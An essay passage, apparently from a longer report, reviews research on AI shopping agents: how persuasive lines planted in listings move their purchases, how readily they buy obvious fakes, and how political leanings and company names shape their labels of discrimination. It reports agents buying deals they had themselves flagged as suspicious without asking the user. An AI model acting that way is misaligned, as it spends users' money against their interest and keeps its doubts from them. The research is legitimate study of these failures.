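In October 2026, Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog* compared three Claude models on identical lists of 20 real products. Each listing gave the product's title, store, price, rating, review count and a short description, and the request was only a search phrase such as "coffee beans". The three models did not all choose the same product in any of the six searches. For coffee beans, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 favoured the dark roast with the most reviews. Opus 5 chose a medium roast in 48 of 50 runs, and its explanation was that this was the safest choice for someone who had stated no preferences.

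Opus 5 was therefore quite consistent, but this came from a default, since the request included nothing about how dark the coffee should be. Companies that build shopping agents add their own instructions, which may narrow or widen such gaps. The test left these instructions out to isolate the model, and it covered only one developer's models.

Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, describe the underlying problem as delegation. An agent cannot observe what a user wants, so it acts on a substitute inferred from the prompt, earlier conversations, past behaviour and any demographic details it has. The office manager's request for toner supplies little of this information. One model might check the sellers' court records, while another might choose a seller with a reassuring statement on its website. Each model's existing associations with particular firms could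 widen the difference. The two office managers could then give the same instruction, mean the same thing by it and still buy from different companies because their agents run on different models.

### What sellers can write into a listing

Sellers have an obvious interest in supplying the feature that an agent is looking for. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how far a single sentence in a listing could influence a purchase. They offered models two products matched on price, rating and specifications, and added a sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts." to one of them. They then raised the price of that product until the model chose it only half the time. In symbols, the price-equivalent of the sentence is

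PE = inf{g : S(g) ≤ ½},

where g is the extra price as a share of the original, and S(g) is the share of trials in which the model still chooses the product with the sentence. PE is the smallest premium that cancels the sentence's advantage.

The main audit covered 113,472 trials, seven models and two kinds of product, headphones and coffee machines. On headphones, GPT-4o's price-equivalent was 19.8% for the experts' recommendation and 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 item, for a claim that the product was a bestseller chosen by over 10,000 customers. For a warning that only a few were left, the price-equivalent was only 1.6%. Counting choices at equal prices would have made scarcity look like a powerful cue, because GPT-4o chose the product with the warning 95% of the time in that case.

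GPT-4o also gave more weight to relevant endorsements. A recommendation by "audio experts" was worth about 1.9% on a coffee machine, compared with 21.6% for one from suitable experts. If this carries over to ethical conditions, a seller's statement about fair hiring might have little effect on an ordinary order but a large one when the user has mentioned discrimination. The audit did not include such a statement.

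The price-equivalents differ sharply between models, but they reflect sensitivity to price as well as gullibility. If a sentence adds *a* to a product's appeal and each percentage point of price subtracts *b*, a premium of *a/b* percent cancels the sentence's effect. A model can therefore have a low price-equivalent because the sentence adds little appeal or because higher prices strongly reduce it. Claude Sonnet's figure for the experts' recommendation was only 1.6%, largely because of its sensitivity to price. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing headphones with a strong bestseller claim at more than double the price, but it also often chose the more expensive of two identical products.

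The audit dates from October 2026, but its reference model is from 2024, and it had only six pairs for each kind of product. A test with newer models, including GPT-6.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, suggests that the problem persists. Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* tested nine models on 6,156 shopping trips for Christmas presents. On about half of the trips, one of the ten listings was an obvious fake, with a perfect rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price about a fifth to a quarter of the other listings' prices. The models bought it on 37% of those trips.

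Each company's best model bought the fake less often than the company's cheaper models did. Claude Opus never bought it in 360 trips, while Claude Haiku bought it 60% of the time. Gemini 4 Argon bought it 16% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 22%. Position mattered here too, since the models bought the fake on 65% of the trips where it came first and 34% of the others.

Stating a preference made the models more likely to buy the fake. They bought it on 19% of trips when the user expressed no preference, 40% when the user asked for the very best and 53% when the user asked for the best value. The fake had a low price and a high rating, which a model would take as signs of value. In 315 cases a model wrote that a deal looked suspicious, yet in 137 of them it bought the fake anyway, and it never asked the user about the deal. An unverified claim to treat all staff equally could similarly mislead an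 agent looking for signs of fairness.

### What avoidance should cost

Raising a price until an agent is evenly split between two options could also measure how strongly it interprets "avoid". A researcher would offer the agent the same toner from two sellers, one of which had lost a discrimination case, and raise the other seller's price until the agent chose each seller half the time. The price difference at that point would show how much more the agent would pay to follow the instruction, such as 3% or 60%.

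The closest existing measurements are of how models trade a user's comfort for money. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) asked six models to decide for a user whether to accept money in return for waiting, walking, going hungry or enduring pain. They varied the payment from €0.10 to €1,000 and estimated the amount at which each model would accept half the time. The table gives some of these amounts in euros. The second column is from a version of the prompt where the user asked for help in the first person.

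| Model | Wait an hour for an appointment | Same wait, first person | Walk 5 km | Wait an extra hour for food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | 1.19 | 2.57 | 2.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.92 | 1.64 | 4.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.82 | 4.41 | 4.03 | 5.93 |
| GPT-4o | 5.32 | 2.49 | 22.25 | 23.18 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.95 | 2.93 | 2.84 | under 0.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.09 | 6.74 | 8.57 | 52.47 |

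Claude 3.5 Sonnet valued an hour of the user's time at more than 50 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash did. If someone offered €5 for the hour, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek would usually have accepted, Claude would usually have refused, and GPT-4o would have accepted about half the time. The prompt specified that the user had no other commitments that day but not how much the user minded waiting, so each model used its own default.

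An agent following an ethical condition has to give up some of the user's money or time for the sake of a value. The weight it gives to delays by default could affect whether it follows the condition. If the only seller with a clean record needs three weeks to deliver the toner, a model that gives delays a lot of weight might order from an excluded company to get the printer working, while one that gives them almost none would have little reason to break the instruction.

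The amounts also changed with details that should hardly matter. Putting the request in the first person more than halved the amount GPT-4o required for an hour's wait and more than doubled the amount DeepSeek required. Llama accepted about €1 for the hour in English but refused anything under €1,000 in Chinese. Asking the models to reason before answering lowered the amount all six required, though it also reduced some odd behaviour, such as refusing money that involved no wait.

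All six models are now old. Reusens and colleagues, two of whom worked on the pricing study, take its results to show that larger and newer models have sharper and more stable preferences. A current agent may therefore be less sensitive to wording, but a stable price can still be wrong for a particular user. Llama's price for an hour's wait stayed between €0.92 and €0.96 in every English version of the prompt, whether the appointment was with a doctor, a lawyer or a hairdresser. Many people would want more than that for an hour of their time.

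## Political leanings in classification and labelling

After looking up a seller's record, a shopping agent still has to decide whether the record amounts to discrimination. This is a labelling task, in which a model assigns each item to a category, such as "discriminates" or "does not discriminate". The result could depend on the model's political leaning, a systematic tendency to favour one political side in its answers or labels. For example, a left-leaning model might exclude a wholesaler for closing its mentoring scheme for Black employees, while a right-leaning model might exclude a wholesaler that kept such a scheme.

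### Questionnaire answers and labels

Researchers first looked for political leanings by giving models questionnaires written for people. In 2024, David Rozado gave eleven political orientation tests to 24 models and found most of them left of centre. A 2025 test of leading models on 2,500 political statements placed all of them left of centre, according to *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026).

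A model's answers to a political questionnaire do not establish how it labels real items. Answering a questionnaire means accepting or rejecting propositions, while labelling requires weighing evidence and applying a category. A model that agrees that corporations have too much power might still classify a wholesaler's court record the same way as one that disagrees. Its mistakes could also come from missing a fact in the record rather than from a political leaning.

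A model's score on a political test varies with how the test is given. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families on the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions and produces an economic score and a social score, each from −10 to 10. The study ran the test under 300 combinations of language, wording and answer format, because a single run can't separate the model's tendencies from the effects of the format. Changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The larger models were on average economically left-wing and socially libertarian. The smallest model scored near the centre, but only because its answers leaned left and right equally often, as random answers would.

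*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) concedes that many questionnaire studies have poor methods, but argues that the lean is real because so many of their results agree. That is a reasonable inference about questionnaire answers, although studies that share a flaw can agree because of it. It doesn't establish whether models show the same lean when they label something.

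Debevc and colleagues tested this link by giving the models political personas, which are instructions to answer as someone with particular views. The economic score of Gemma 3 12B moved from −2.73 to −7.42 with a Marxist persona and to 6.94 with a free-market one. The models then labelled 13,320 posts as hate speech or not, with and without personas. The personas accounted for a standard deviation of at most 0.13 in the probability that a model assigned to "hate speech". Personas that moved the economic score across most of the questionnaire's range therefore had only a modest effect on the labels, though a shift of 0.13 is enough to change the label of a borderline post.

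*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle et al., 2025) found a similar pattern in six models. Political personas barely changed the models' overall accuracy but did change how readily they called content harmful. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) compared models with heavy safety training to "uncensored" versions with little of it. The heavily trained models labelled hate speech more accurately (69.0% against 64.1%), and political personas influenced them less. That resistance could frustrate a user who tells the agent about their politics and wants it to judge companies accordingly.

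### Where a labeller draws the line

Labels can change while accuracy stays the same, because a labeller can trade one kind of error for another. Suppose two labellers read the same files on ten stationery sellers and rank them identically by evidence of discrimination. One excludes the three worst sellers and the other excludes the seven worst. They disagree about four sellers because the first labeller requires more evidence to exclude one.

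Signal detection theory, a statistical account of such decisions, separates the ability to tell items apart from the position of the line. Suppose each item gives the labeller an impression of some strength, x. For harmless items x varies around 0, and for harmful items around a higher value, d, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The labeller applies the label whenever x is above a line, c. If p is the true share of harmful items and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

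harmless items flagged = 1 − Φ(c),

harmful items caught = 1 − Φ(c − d),

share labelled harmful = p × (harmful items caught) + (1 − p) × (harmless items flagged).

Two labellers can be equally good at telling harmful items from harmless ones (d = 1.4) and still label different shares of them harmful. In a set where 43% of the items are harmful, a labeller with its threshold at 0.7 will label 46% of all items harmful, while one with its threshold at −0.2 will label 74%.

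Real models can differ by this much. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) audited how three small open models labelled 500 tweets, 43.0% of which human annotators had classed as hate speech. The last two columns of the table apply the formulas above to the error rates from that audit.

| Model | Hateful tweets missed | Harmless tweets flagged | Share labelled hate speech | Ability, d | Line, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
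| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 43.0% | 1.19 | 0.71 |
| Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 75.2% | 1.37 | −0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% | 70.6% | 1.43 | −0.08 |

Mistral was slightly better than Zephyr at telling hateful tweets from harmless ones, but it overestimated the amount of hate speech by 32 percentage points. With the same ability but Zephyr's threshold for calling a tweet hateful, it would have labelled about 46% of the tweets hateful, so almost all of the excess came from its lower threshold.

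Zephyr's total was exactly right only because its errors happened to cancel out. It missed about 68 hateful tweets and flagged about 68 harmless ones. That would be fine for a researcher who wanted only the total, but the office manager needs an agent that excludes the right sellers, not just the right number of them.

The models' threshold for flagging tweets also varied with the task. When asked to identify offensive language instead of hate speech, Zephyr missed 72.9% of the offensive tweets and flagged only 3.1% of the inoffensive ones. Changing the prompt did not reliably help. Letting Mistral reason before answering lowered its hate-speech estimate from 75.2% to 65.0%, which was still 22 percentage points too high.

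All three models are small by current standards, with 7 billion parameters each, and newer models do much better on clear cases. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four current models on HateCheck, a published set of short hateful and harmless statements. Each scored above 0.95 on balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on hateful statements and its accuracy on harmless ones. But a company's record is rarely as clear as a statement written to test a classifier, and where a model draws the line matters most in doubtful cases.

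A model can appear to set the threshold for a label in the wrong place when it is using a different definition. On HateCheck, all four models made the same error on 26 statements, compared with about three expected by chance. Of these statements, 24 abused an individual or a target outside the benchmark's protected groups, such as "You are human garbage." HateCheck defines hate speech as attacks on protected groups, while the models applied the term to abuse in general. More evidence would not have changed their labels, because the disagreement was over the definition.

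A user who wants to avoid "companies that discriminate" may require a final ruling against a firm or may act on allegations alone. If the user doesn't specify, the model's own standard of evidence determines how many firms it excludes. A strict or lenient standard is not in itself a political leaning if the model applies it equally to a firm accused of bias against white men and one accused of bias against gay staff. The model shows a leaning when it requires more evidence for one of these accusations than for the other.

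### Different lines for different groups

Researchers can check for unequal lines by keeping a statement fixed and changing only the group it is about. Wang and Song used 421 HateCheck templates that exist in identical versions for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. For each template they compared a model's error on one group with its average error on the other six:

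excess error for group g = average over templates of (error on g − mean error on the other six groups).

Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash 4.4 points more often. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but the version about trans people as hate speech. Its explanations showed this kind of contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the statement about women. Adding the benchmark's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not significantly narrow the gap for either model.

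If an agent judged employers the same way, it might treat a woman's complaint about her manager as a personal quarrel and a similar complaint from a trans colleague as discrimination. Both complaints should get the same label under nearly any reading of the user's instruction.

These gaps do not clearly indicate a left or right leaning. Hy4 was also more likely to miss hostility towards immigrants, by 2.9 points, and treated as political commentary a claim that more immigrants in government would ruin the country. One would not expect either gap from a left-leaning labeller. MiniMax M3.1 Flash missed only two of the hateful statements about women. The templates did not cover men, white people or Christians, so they cannot show whether the models require stronger hostility before labelling a statement about a majority group as hateful.

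Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, combined 125 groups with the same hostile, neutral and friendly phrases to make more than 1.3 million sentences, and had seven systems score them for hate speech from 0 to 1. The systems' average scores for identical hostile sentences ranged from 0.588 to 0.970 when the target was Christians and from 0.417 to 0.943 when it was "woke people". The choice of system therefore greatly affected scores both for targets that conservatives care about and for targets that progressives care about.

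On average across the systems, hostile sentences scored 0.822 when the target was a sexual orientation and 0.786 when it was a race, but only 0.557 when it was an ideology. Part of this difference probably arises because most definitions of hate speech, including the one Fasching and Lelkes used, centre on characteristics such as race and sexual orientation. A user who relies on the 1792 Exchange might still think the lower score understates the seriousness of hostility towards conservatives.

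The researchers also estimated the score at which each model switched its label from "not hate speech" to "hate speech". Mistral Large switched at around 0.4 for both Christians and "woke people", and at around 0.5 for Asians. Its threshold varied by group without consistently favouring the left or the right. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the sentences came from a template, so current models may switch at different scores.

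The hate-speech task of Debevc and colleagues uses real posts about majority and minority groups, which allows a comparison between them. Exactly half of the posts about each group were hateful. The table gives results for Gemma 3 27B without a persona. AUC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen hateful post above a randomly chosen harmless one, so it measures how well the model distinguishes the two regardless of the cutoff for calling a post hateful. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

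| Target of the posts | AUC | Hateful posts caught | Share of all posts labelled hateful (true share 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ people | 0.74 | 96% | 81% |
| Christians | 0.75 | 60% | 42% |
| Black people | 0.64 | 80% | 71% |
| White people | 0.64 | 69% | 61% |
| Women | 0.60 | 59% | 53% |
| Men | 0.70 | 68% | 53% |

The model recognised hatred of Christians about as well as hatred of LGBTQ+ people, but it labelled nearly twice as many of the posts about LGBTQ+ people hateful. It also labelled more posts about Black people hateful than posts about white people, although it recognised hatred of both groups equally well. A left-leaning labeller would produce this pattern, but the figures for women and men do not fit it. Other models also differed. Qwen3 8B, for example, labelled 62% of the posts about Black people hateful and 67% of those about white people.

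This evidence is weaker than a test that uses the same wording for every group, because the posts about each group were different. If the hateful posts about Christians were milder or more indirect, a model that applied the same standard to every group would still catch fewer of them.

### Names and party labels

The clearest evidence of a left–right difference comes from swapping names instead of groups. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European news, with versions in six languages. Seven models labelled each sentence as positive, negative or neutral towards the politician named, producing nearly 25 million labels.

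Only the name changes between sentences, so the label should stay the same. The researchers measured inconsistency with entropy, which is zero when every name gets the same label and rises as the labels vary more. It was above zero for every combination of model and language. On average, the models gave more positive labels to sentences about left-wing, centre-left and centrist politicians, and more negative labels to sentences about right-wing and far-right ones. Replacing the politicians with invented people reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it, which suggests that much of it came from what the models had learned about the real politicians. Models have also learned about companies, so a familiar company's name might affect how an agent labels its conduct.

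In *LLMs as annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025) tested whether party names change how language models label political statements. They gave four OpenAI and Meta models 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos. Ten people had labelled the same statements in an earlier experiment, which provided a human comparison. Each statement appeared without a party and with each of four party names. Attributing a statement to the Greens made the models 13.9 percentage points more likely to label it positive towards immigration. Attributing it to the far-right Freedom Party made them 17.2 points more likely to label it negative. The effect persisted when the researchers told the models to ignore party names.

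It is debatable how much of this is bias. The statement "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", for example, could mean more immigration or less, so a reader who knows the party has some reason to prefer one interpretation. In line with this, party names mostly changed the labels of statements that the models had called neutral without them. The human labellers used party names in the same way, but only for the Greens and the Freedom Party, whereas the models also reacted to the names of the centre-left and centre-right parties.

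Companies' statements are often as vague as the instructions. An agent could interpret "We hire the best person for every job" as a promise of fairness at one firm and a retreat from diversity at another because of the firms' reputations. A user who saw only the final list of companies would not know that reputation had affected the result.

*Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) compared how language models and human experts label the political ideology of news articles. An article's sentiment towards its topic affected both sets of labels in the same direction, but models without special training exaggerated the effect. Training them further on the labelling task often brought the effect closer to the size found in the experts' labels.

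### Softening towards neutral

Kotte's audit also included 280 tweets about abortion. According to the human labels, 67.5% opposed it, 16.4% were in favour and 16.1% took neither side. With a plain prompt, Mistral and Qwen2.5 labelled only 43.9% of the tweets as opposed, and Zephyr only 27.9%. The models labelled many of the other opposed tweets as neutral. Letting Mistral reason first gave the closest estimate, 53.9%, which was still 13.6 points below the human figure.

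If a model relabelled half of the committed tweets on each side as neutral, opposition to abortion would fall by about 34 points and support by about 8, because more of the tweets oppose it. Softening both sides equally could therefore look like a bias against conservatives, since opposition to abortion is mostly a conservative position. A set of tweets with equal numbers on each side would show more clearly whether the models soften one position more than the other.

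Softening differs from setting the threshold for a label too high, although a shopper might not notice the difference. A labeller with a high threshold requires stronger evidence before it applies a label, whereas these models avoided committing to a position even on tweets that human readers found clear. In a shopping task, an agent that excludes only the sellers it has labelled "discriminates" will keep every seller it has given a softer label, such as "mixed record" or "no clear evidence". This favours companies with bad records, whichever political side complains about them.

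### Variation by model, language and task

The evidence doesn't show that all models share one leaning. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) built networks from people's and models' word associations, then measured how strongly "Democrat" and "Republican" activated words for emotions. Llama 3 linked anger, disgust, fear and sadness more to Democrats, while Mistral and the human participants linked them more to Republicans. Anthropic's Haiku was close to neutral, apart from a stronger link between fear and Republicans. These word associations are less direct evidence of how models make labelling decisions than the sentences about politicians.

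Elbouanani and colleagues also found stronger political differences in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. Llama 3 8B showed no significant penalty for far-right politicians in Arabic, but Llama 3 70B did. In general, the larger models had stronger leanings that varied less between languages. If this holds for today's much larger models, better reading ability will not remove these leanings.

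A model's apparent leaning can also depend on the subject of the task. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had models vote on real motions: 2,701 from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They then compared the models' votes with those of the parties, whose positions political scientists had already rated. In the Netherlands, the models were close to the progressive parties on economic questions. On social and cultural questions, where a higher score means more traditional, the models scored between 5 and 6 and most of the progressive parties between 1 and 2. This placed the models near moderate or mildly traditional parties such as the Christian Democrats. In Norway the models were closer to the core of the progressive bloc, and in Spain they fell between the moderate left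 and the centre.

Discrimination is usually a social question and sometimes an economic one, so a model's overall political position reveals little about how it would judge a mentoring scheme. However, the models in Chen and colleagues' study treated right-wing conservative parties less favourably in all three countries, which agrees with the results on politicians' names. It is therefore plausible that an agent would be harsher on a firm with strong ties to the right. None of these experiments tested this on companies, and Hy4's failure to detect hostility towards women suggests that a general leaning may not predict a particular label.

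### Neutrality tests and federal rules

The US government now addresses political leanings in language models through its purchasing. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI" in federal agencies. The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued instructions for carrying it out that December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires new federal contracts for language models to cover two principles. Models must be truthful on factual questions and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be ideologically neutral. Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user has prompted those judgments or can readily see them. The Department of Energy (2026) passed these requirements on to its contracting staff in May.

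The rules require vendors to supply an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased outputs. They do not require the model to pass a test. An agency can also request the developer's instructions to the model, including those on questions that are "subject to individual interpretation", and the results and methods of the developer's own bias tests. The memorandum exempts national security systems and will expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. It does not cover a private firm's shopping agent, though a developer might sell the same model to agencies and private firms.

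OMB mentions pairs of prompts on political topics as an example of a developer's bias test. A tester could request the best argument for affirmative action and then the best argument against it, and compare how willing and thorough the model is each time. This measures whether the model gives both sides equal help, but a model could write two equally good essays and still require far more evidence to label one kind of treatment discriminatory than another. The developer also chooses the pairs, and a test built around well-known controversies might never include ordinary cases such as a stationery wholesaler's hiring record.

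Testers could adapt the method to labelling by checking whether a model gives the same label to two mentoring schemes that are identical except that one is restricted to Black employees and the other to white employees. But matching labels are neutral only on a symmetrical account of discrimination. On the group disadvantage view, the schemes differ in the most important respect, so a model that labels them alike is wrong. Whoever writes the scoring rule therefore has to choose between the two accounts, although the test was meant to avoid that choice.

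The neutrality principle has the same difficulty. It is worded in terms of intention, but training can lead a model to draw the line in the wrong place, or in different places for different groups, without anyone having planned it. Wang and Song needed hundreds of matched statements to find the gap for women in models with excellent overall scores. By contrast, a definition of discrimination that a developer writes down is clearly intentional, and either side could call it partisan. Under the memorandum's exception, the developer could keep such a definition if users can readily see it. An agent that told the office manager which definition it had applied would therefore be in a stronger position than one that applied it silently.

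## What models believe about companies

Two agents that apply the same definition of discrimination can exclude different companies because they have different information about those companies. Some of this information comes from the text used to train the model, and some comes from pages the agent retrieves during the task. A model's "beliefs" about a company are patterns in its answers, such as a tendency to judge that company more leniently than another with the same record.

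### Training and retrieval

Training leaves a model with an impression of a company before the agent looks anything up. The impression is usually fullest for famous firms, while a small stationery wholesaler may not appear in the training data at all. Training data also stops at a cutoff date. *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-4.1's cutoff as June 2024, so its training could not have included Walmart's departure from the Corporate Equality Index in November 2024.

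Models can judge a company too favorably when they lack information about it. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) cites research finding that models trained in the United States make more optimistic forecasts for Chinese firms, and attributes this to uneven training data. An agent could similarly mistake a lack of English-language reports about a foreign manufacturer for a clean record.

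Retrieval can fill these gaps, but each kind of page has its own slant. News outlets cover large companies more, and may report an accusation prominently but its dismissal briefly or not at all. A rating reflects the rater's criteria, and an activist list includes only conduct that its compilers oppose. A company's website will describe its equal opportunities policy but probably not its settlements. If two agents each read only the first few search results, one might find mostly press releases and the other mostly lawsuits.

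### When evidence conflicts with training

Lee and colleagues tested how models handle evidence that contradicts their existing view of a company. They chose 427 companies that had been in the S&P 500 share index for five years, so that models would probably know them. A separate model invented reasons to buy and sell each company's shares, and every reason predicted a price change of 5%. Six models then saw equal numbers of reasons on both sides and chose whether to buy or sell, ten times per company. The strength of a model's view was

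π = |number of buy decisions − number of sell decisions| / 10.

A model that always made the same choice would score 1, and one that chose at random would average about 0.25, because ten random choices rarely split evenly. Llama 4 Scout averaged between 0.75 and 0.96 depending on the industry, while GPT-4.1 averaged between 0.34 and 0.48. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.86 on the largest quarter of companies and 0.67 on the smallest. The paper interprets this as a preference for large companies, but the formula ignores whether the model chose to buy or sell, so the difference shows only that DeepSeek-V3 chose more consistently when the company was large.

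The researchers then gave the models more evidence against their usual choice than for it. The models nearly always changed their decision when all the evidence went against that choice, but they did so much less often when the prompt included some evidence for it.

A company's record on discrimination is often mixed in this way. It may include both a lawsuit and a diversity award, for example. The model's earlier impression of the company could then decide how it judges the company. If an agent found only a court ruling, it would probably accept the ruling. However, the experiment used invented evidence about share prices, and the researchers warn that reasoning models might just add up the predicted percentages.

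*Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) found a weaker effect of training when models recommend products. Models almost always chose familiar brands when the products were otherwise identical, but this advantage disappeared once the products differed in quality. An agent that finds nothing about discrimination at any of four toner sellers is closer to the case of identical products, so it may choose the most familiar seller.

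### Surveys on ESG

Investors use the term ESG for a company's environmental, social and governance performance. The social part includes diversity and the treatment of employees, so models' answers about ESG offer some indirect evidence of how they might assess discrimination.

Li and Yu (2025), in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral questions from two earlier surveys, one of professional fund managers and one of US retail investors. They count ten models, but their tables list twelve versions. Each model answered every question 100 times. One question was how material eight environmental and social issues were to a company's long-term value, from 0 (immaterial) to 4 (highly material). The table shows four of the issues and the overall average.

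| Issue | Fund managers | Average of models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas emissions | 2.50 | 3.41 | 2.00 and 4.00 |
| Employee well-being | 2.59 | 3.22 | 2.78 and 4.00 |
| Treatment of suppliers | 2.31 | 2.36 | 1.29 and 3.00 |
| Demographic diversity | 1.68 | 1.95 | 1.00 and 3.00 |
| All eight issues | 2.29 | 2.84 | 2.10 and 3.62 |

On average, the models rated every issue as more material than the fund managers did, but the gap on diversity was less than a third of the gap on emissions. Five of the twelve versions rated diversity lower than the fund managers did. GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the study, had the same overall average as the fund managers, 2.29.

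The models also predicted higher returns than the fund managers did for companies with good environmental and social records. On a scale from −2 (strongly underperform) to 2 (strongly outperform), the models rated these companies' future returns 1.19 on average, compared with the managers' 0.57. A third of the managers would not accept any loss of returns to improve a company's record, but no model gave this answer. When asked for the main reason to hold ESG investments, the models chose "it is the right thing to do" 61% of the time, compared with 24% of retail investors.

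On some questions the models differed much less than people did. Their forecasts of ten-year returns had standard deviations of 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points, compared with about 4 to 5 for retail investors. Every model's answers showed high concern about climate change, while only 49% of the investors' did. Part of this contrast comes from the method, because each model's figure is an average of 100 answers, while each investor answered once per survey. The models' ratings of diversity varied widely, from 1 to 3.

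Li and Yu told the models to answer as a fund manager or a retail investor, and models may judge suppliers differently when helping an office manager. When Li and Yu removed the role from the prompts for four older GPT models, the average materiality rating rose from 2.75 to 2.93, so the role probably did not cause the tilt. The rating of diversity hardly changed. But Li and Yu did not ask about particular companies in either version. A model could rate diversity as very important to profits and still label a firm discriminatory only on strong evidence.

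### Analysts who adopted AI

Li and Yu also looked for signs that models' views on ESG influence the people who use them. They ran a program that detects AI-written text on 32,516 reports by stock analysts from 2023 and 2024. It flagged 105 reports, written by 59 of the 811 analysts. The companies these 59 analysts recommended buying had an average ESG score from the ratings firm MSCI of 4.17 before their first flagged report and 4.52 afterwards. They also became more optimistic about high-scoring companies than other analysts covering the same firms.

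These data can't show that AI caused the change, because the analysts chose when to start using it. A new employer or a growing interest in sustainability could have affected both that choice and their recommendations. The average score of companies they recommended selling also rose, from 4.34 to 4.45, but the increase was not statistically significant. The program can't distinguish an analyst who asked a model for its opinion of a company from one who asked it to tidy a paragraph. It would also miss analysts who consulted a model but wrote the report themselves.

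### Corporate social responsibility

Models' answers differ more sharply on what companies owe their shareholders. In *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility*, Ontrup, Bush and colleagues (2025) gave five models two questionnaires about business ethics and green supply chains, 100 times each. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree), the average ratings for the statement "If the stockholders are unhappy, nothing else matters" were 1.81 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2.69 for GPT-4o, 2.86 for Mistral 7B, 6.96 for DeepSeek V3 and 7.43 for Llama 3.3. This difference could matter when an employer defends a rule with unequal effects on grounds of cost, because a model that favours shareholders' interests might be more likely to accept that defence.

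However, Llama also gave the maximum score every time to the statement that being ethical and socially responsible is the most important thing a firm can do, so its answers may only reflect a tendency to agree with whatever statement it sees. Models' answers to related statements in the ethics questionnaire were often inconsistent, so the researchers relied on single statements instead of combined scores.

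The answers also changed when the prompt told the model it worked for an organisation with a particular culture. Models agreed most that social responsibility and profit are compatible when the culture was cooperative and family-like, and least when it was competitive and focused on results. A firm that describes its culture in its purchasing agent's instructions might therefore unintentionally influence how the agent judges suppliers.

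### The effect of a company's name

Unlike the two surveys, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) tested how models judge named companies, by swapping 1,200 company names into otherwise identical sentences. GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,000 sentences per task, each with a blank for the company's name and enough evidence to determine the correct label. Sixteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, then labelled the sentences in English, Russian and Chinese. One task was to detect regulatory violations, which is similar to deciding whether a seller's record shows discrimination.

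Each label had a value, with higher values for more favourable labels. The researchers compared a model's score for a sentence with one company's name, s, with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its scores for the same sentence across all the companies:

δ = (s − μ) / σ.

A company's bias score is the average of δ over all the sentences, and it is positive if the company's name makes favourable labels more likely. Across all tasks, Google had the highest score (0.82), followed by Microsoft (0.69) and Coca-Cola (0.64). Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA, had the lowest (−0.59). TEPCO, which operated the Fukushima nuclear plant, scored −0.28. Western companies scored slightly higher on average than companies from the Global South.

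How the models treated an industry also depended on the task. Financial companies averaged 0.103 when the models judged product quality but −0.139 when they looked for violations, while agricultural companies did worse on quality and better on violations. So a bank could be more likely than a farm supplier to get an unfavourable label for the same conduct.

The scores do not measure how often the name changes a label. If a model's answers hardly vary between companies, σ is very small, and a company can have a high score even if none of its labels change. The audit excluded closed models such as GPT and Gemini. Larger models showed stronger effects, but training models to follow instructions weakened them, so it is unclear how large the effects would be in a current shopping agent. Hiding sellers' names while the agent judges their records would be a simple way to reduce these effects.

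### When the model's developer is on the list

An agent may have to judge the company that made its model. Suppose the office manager asks it to choose an AI writing service and avoid companies that discriminate. The candidates could include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and the agent probably runs on a model from one of them.

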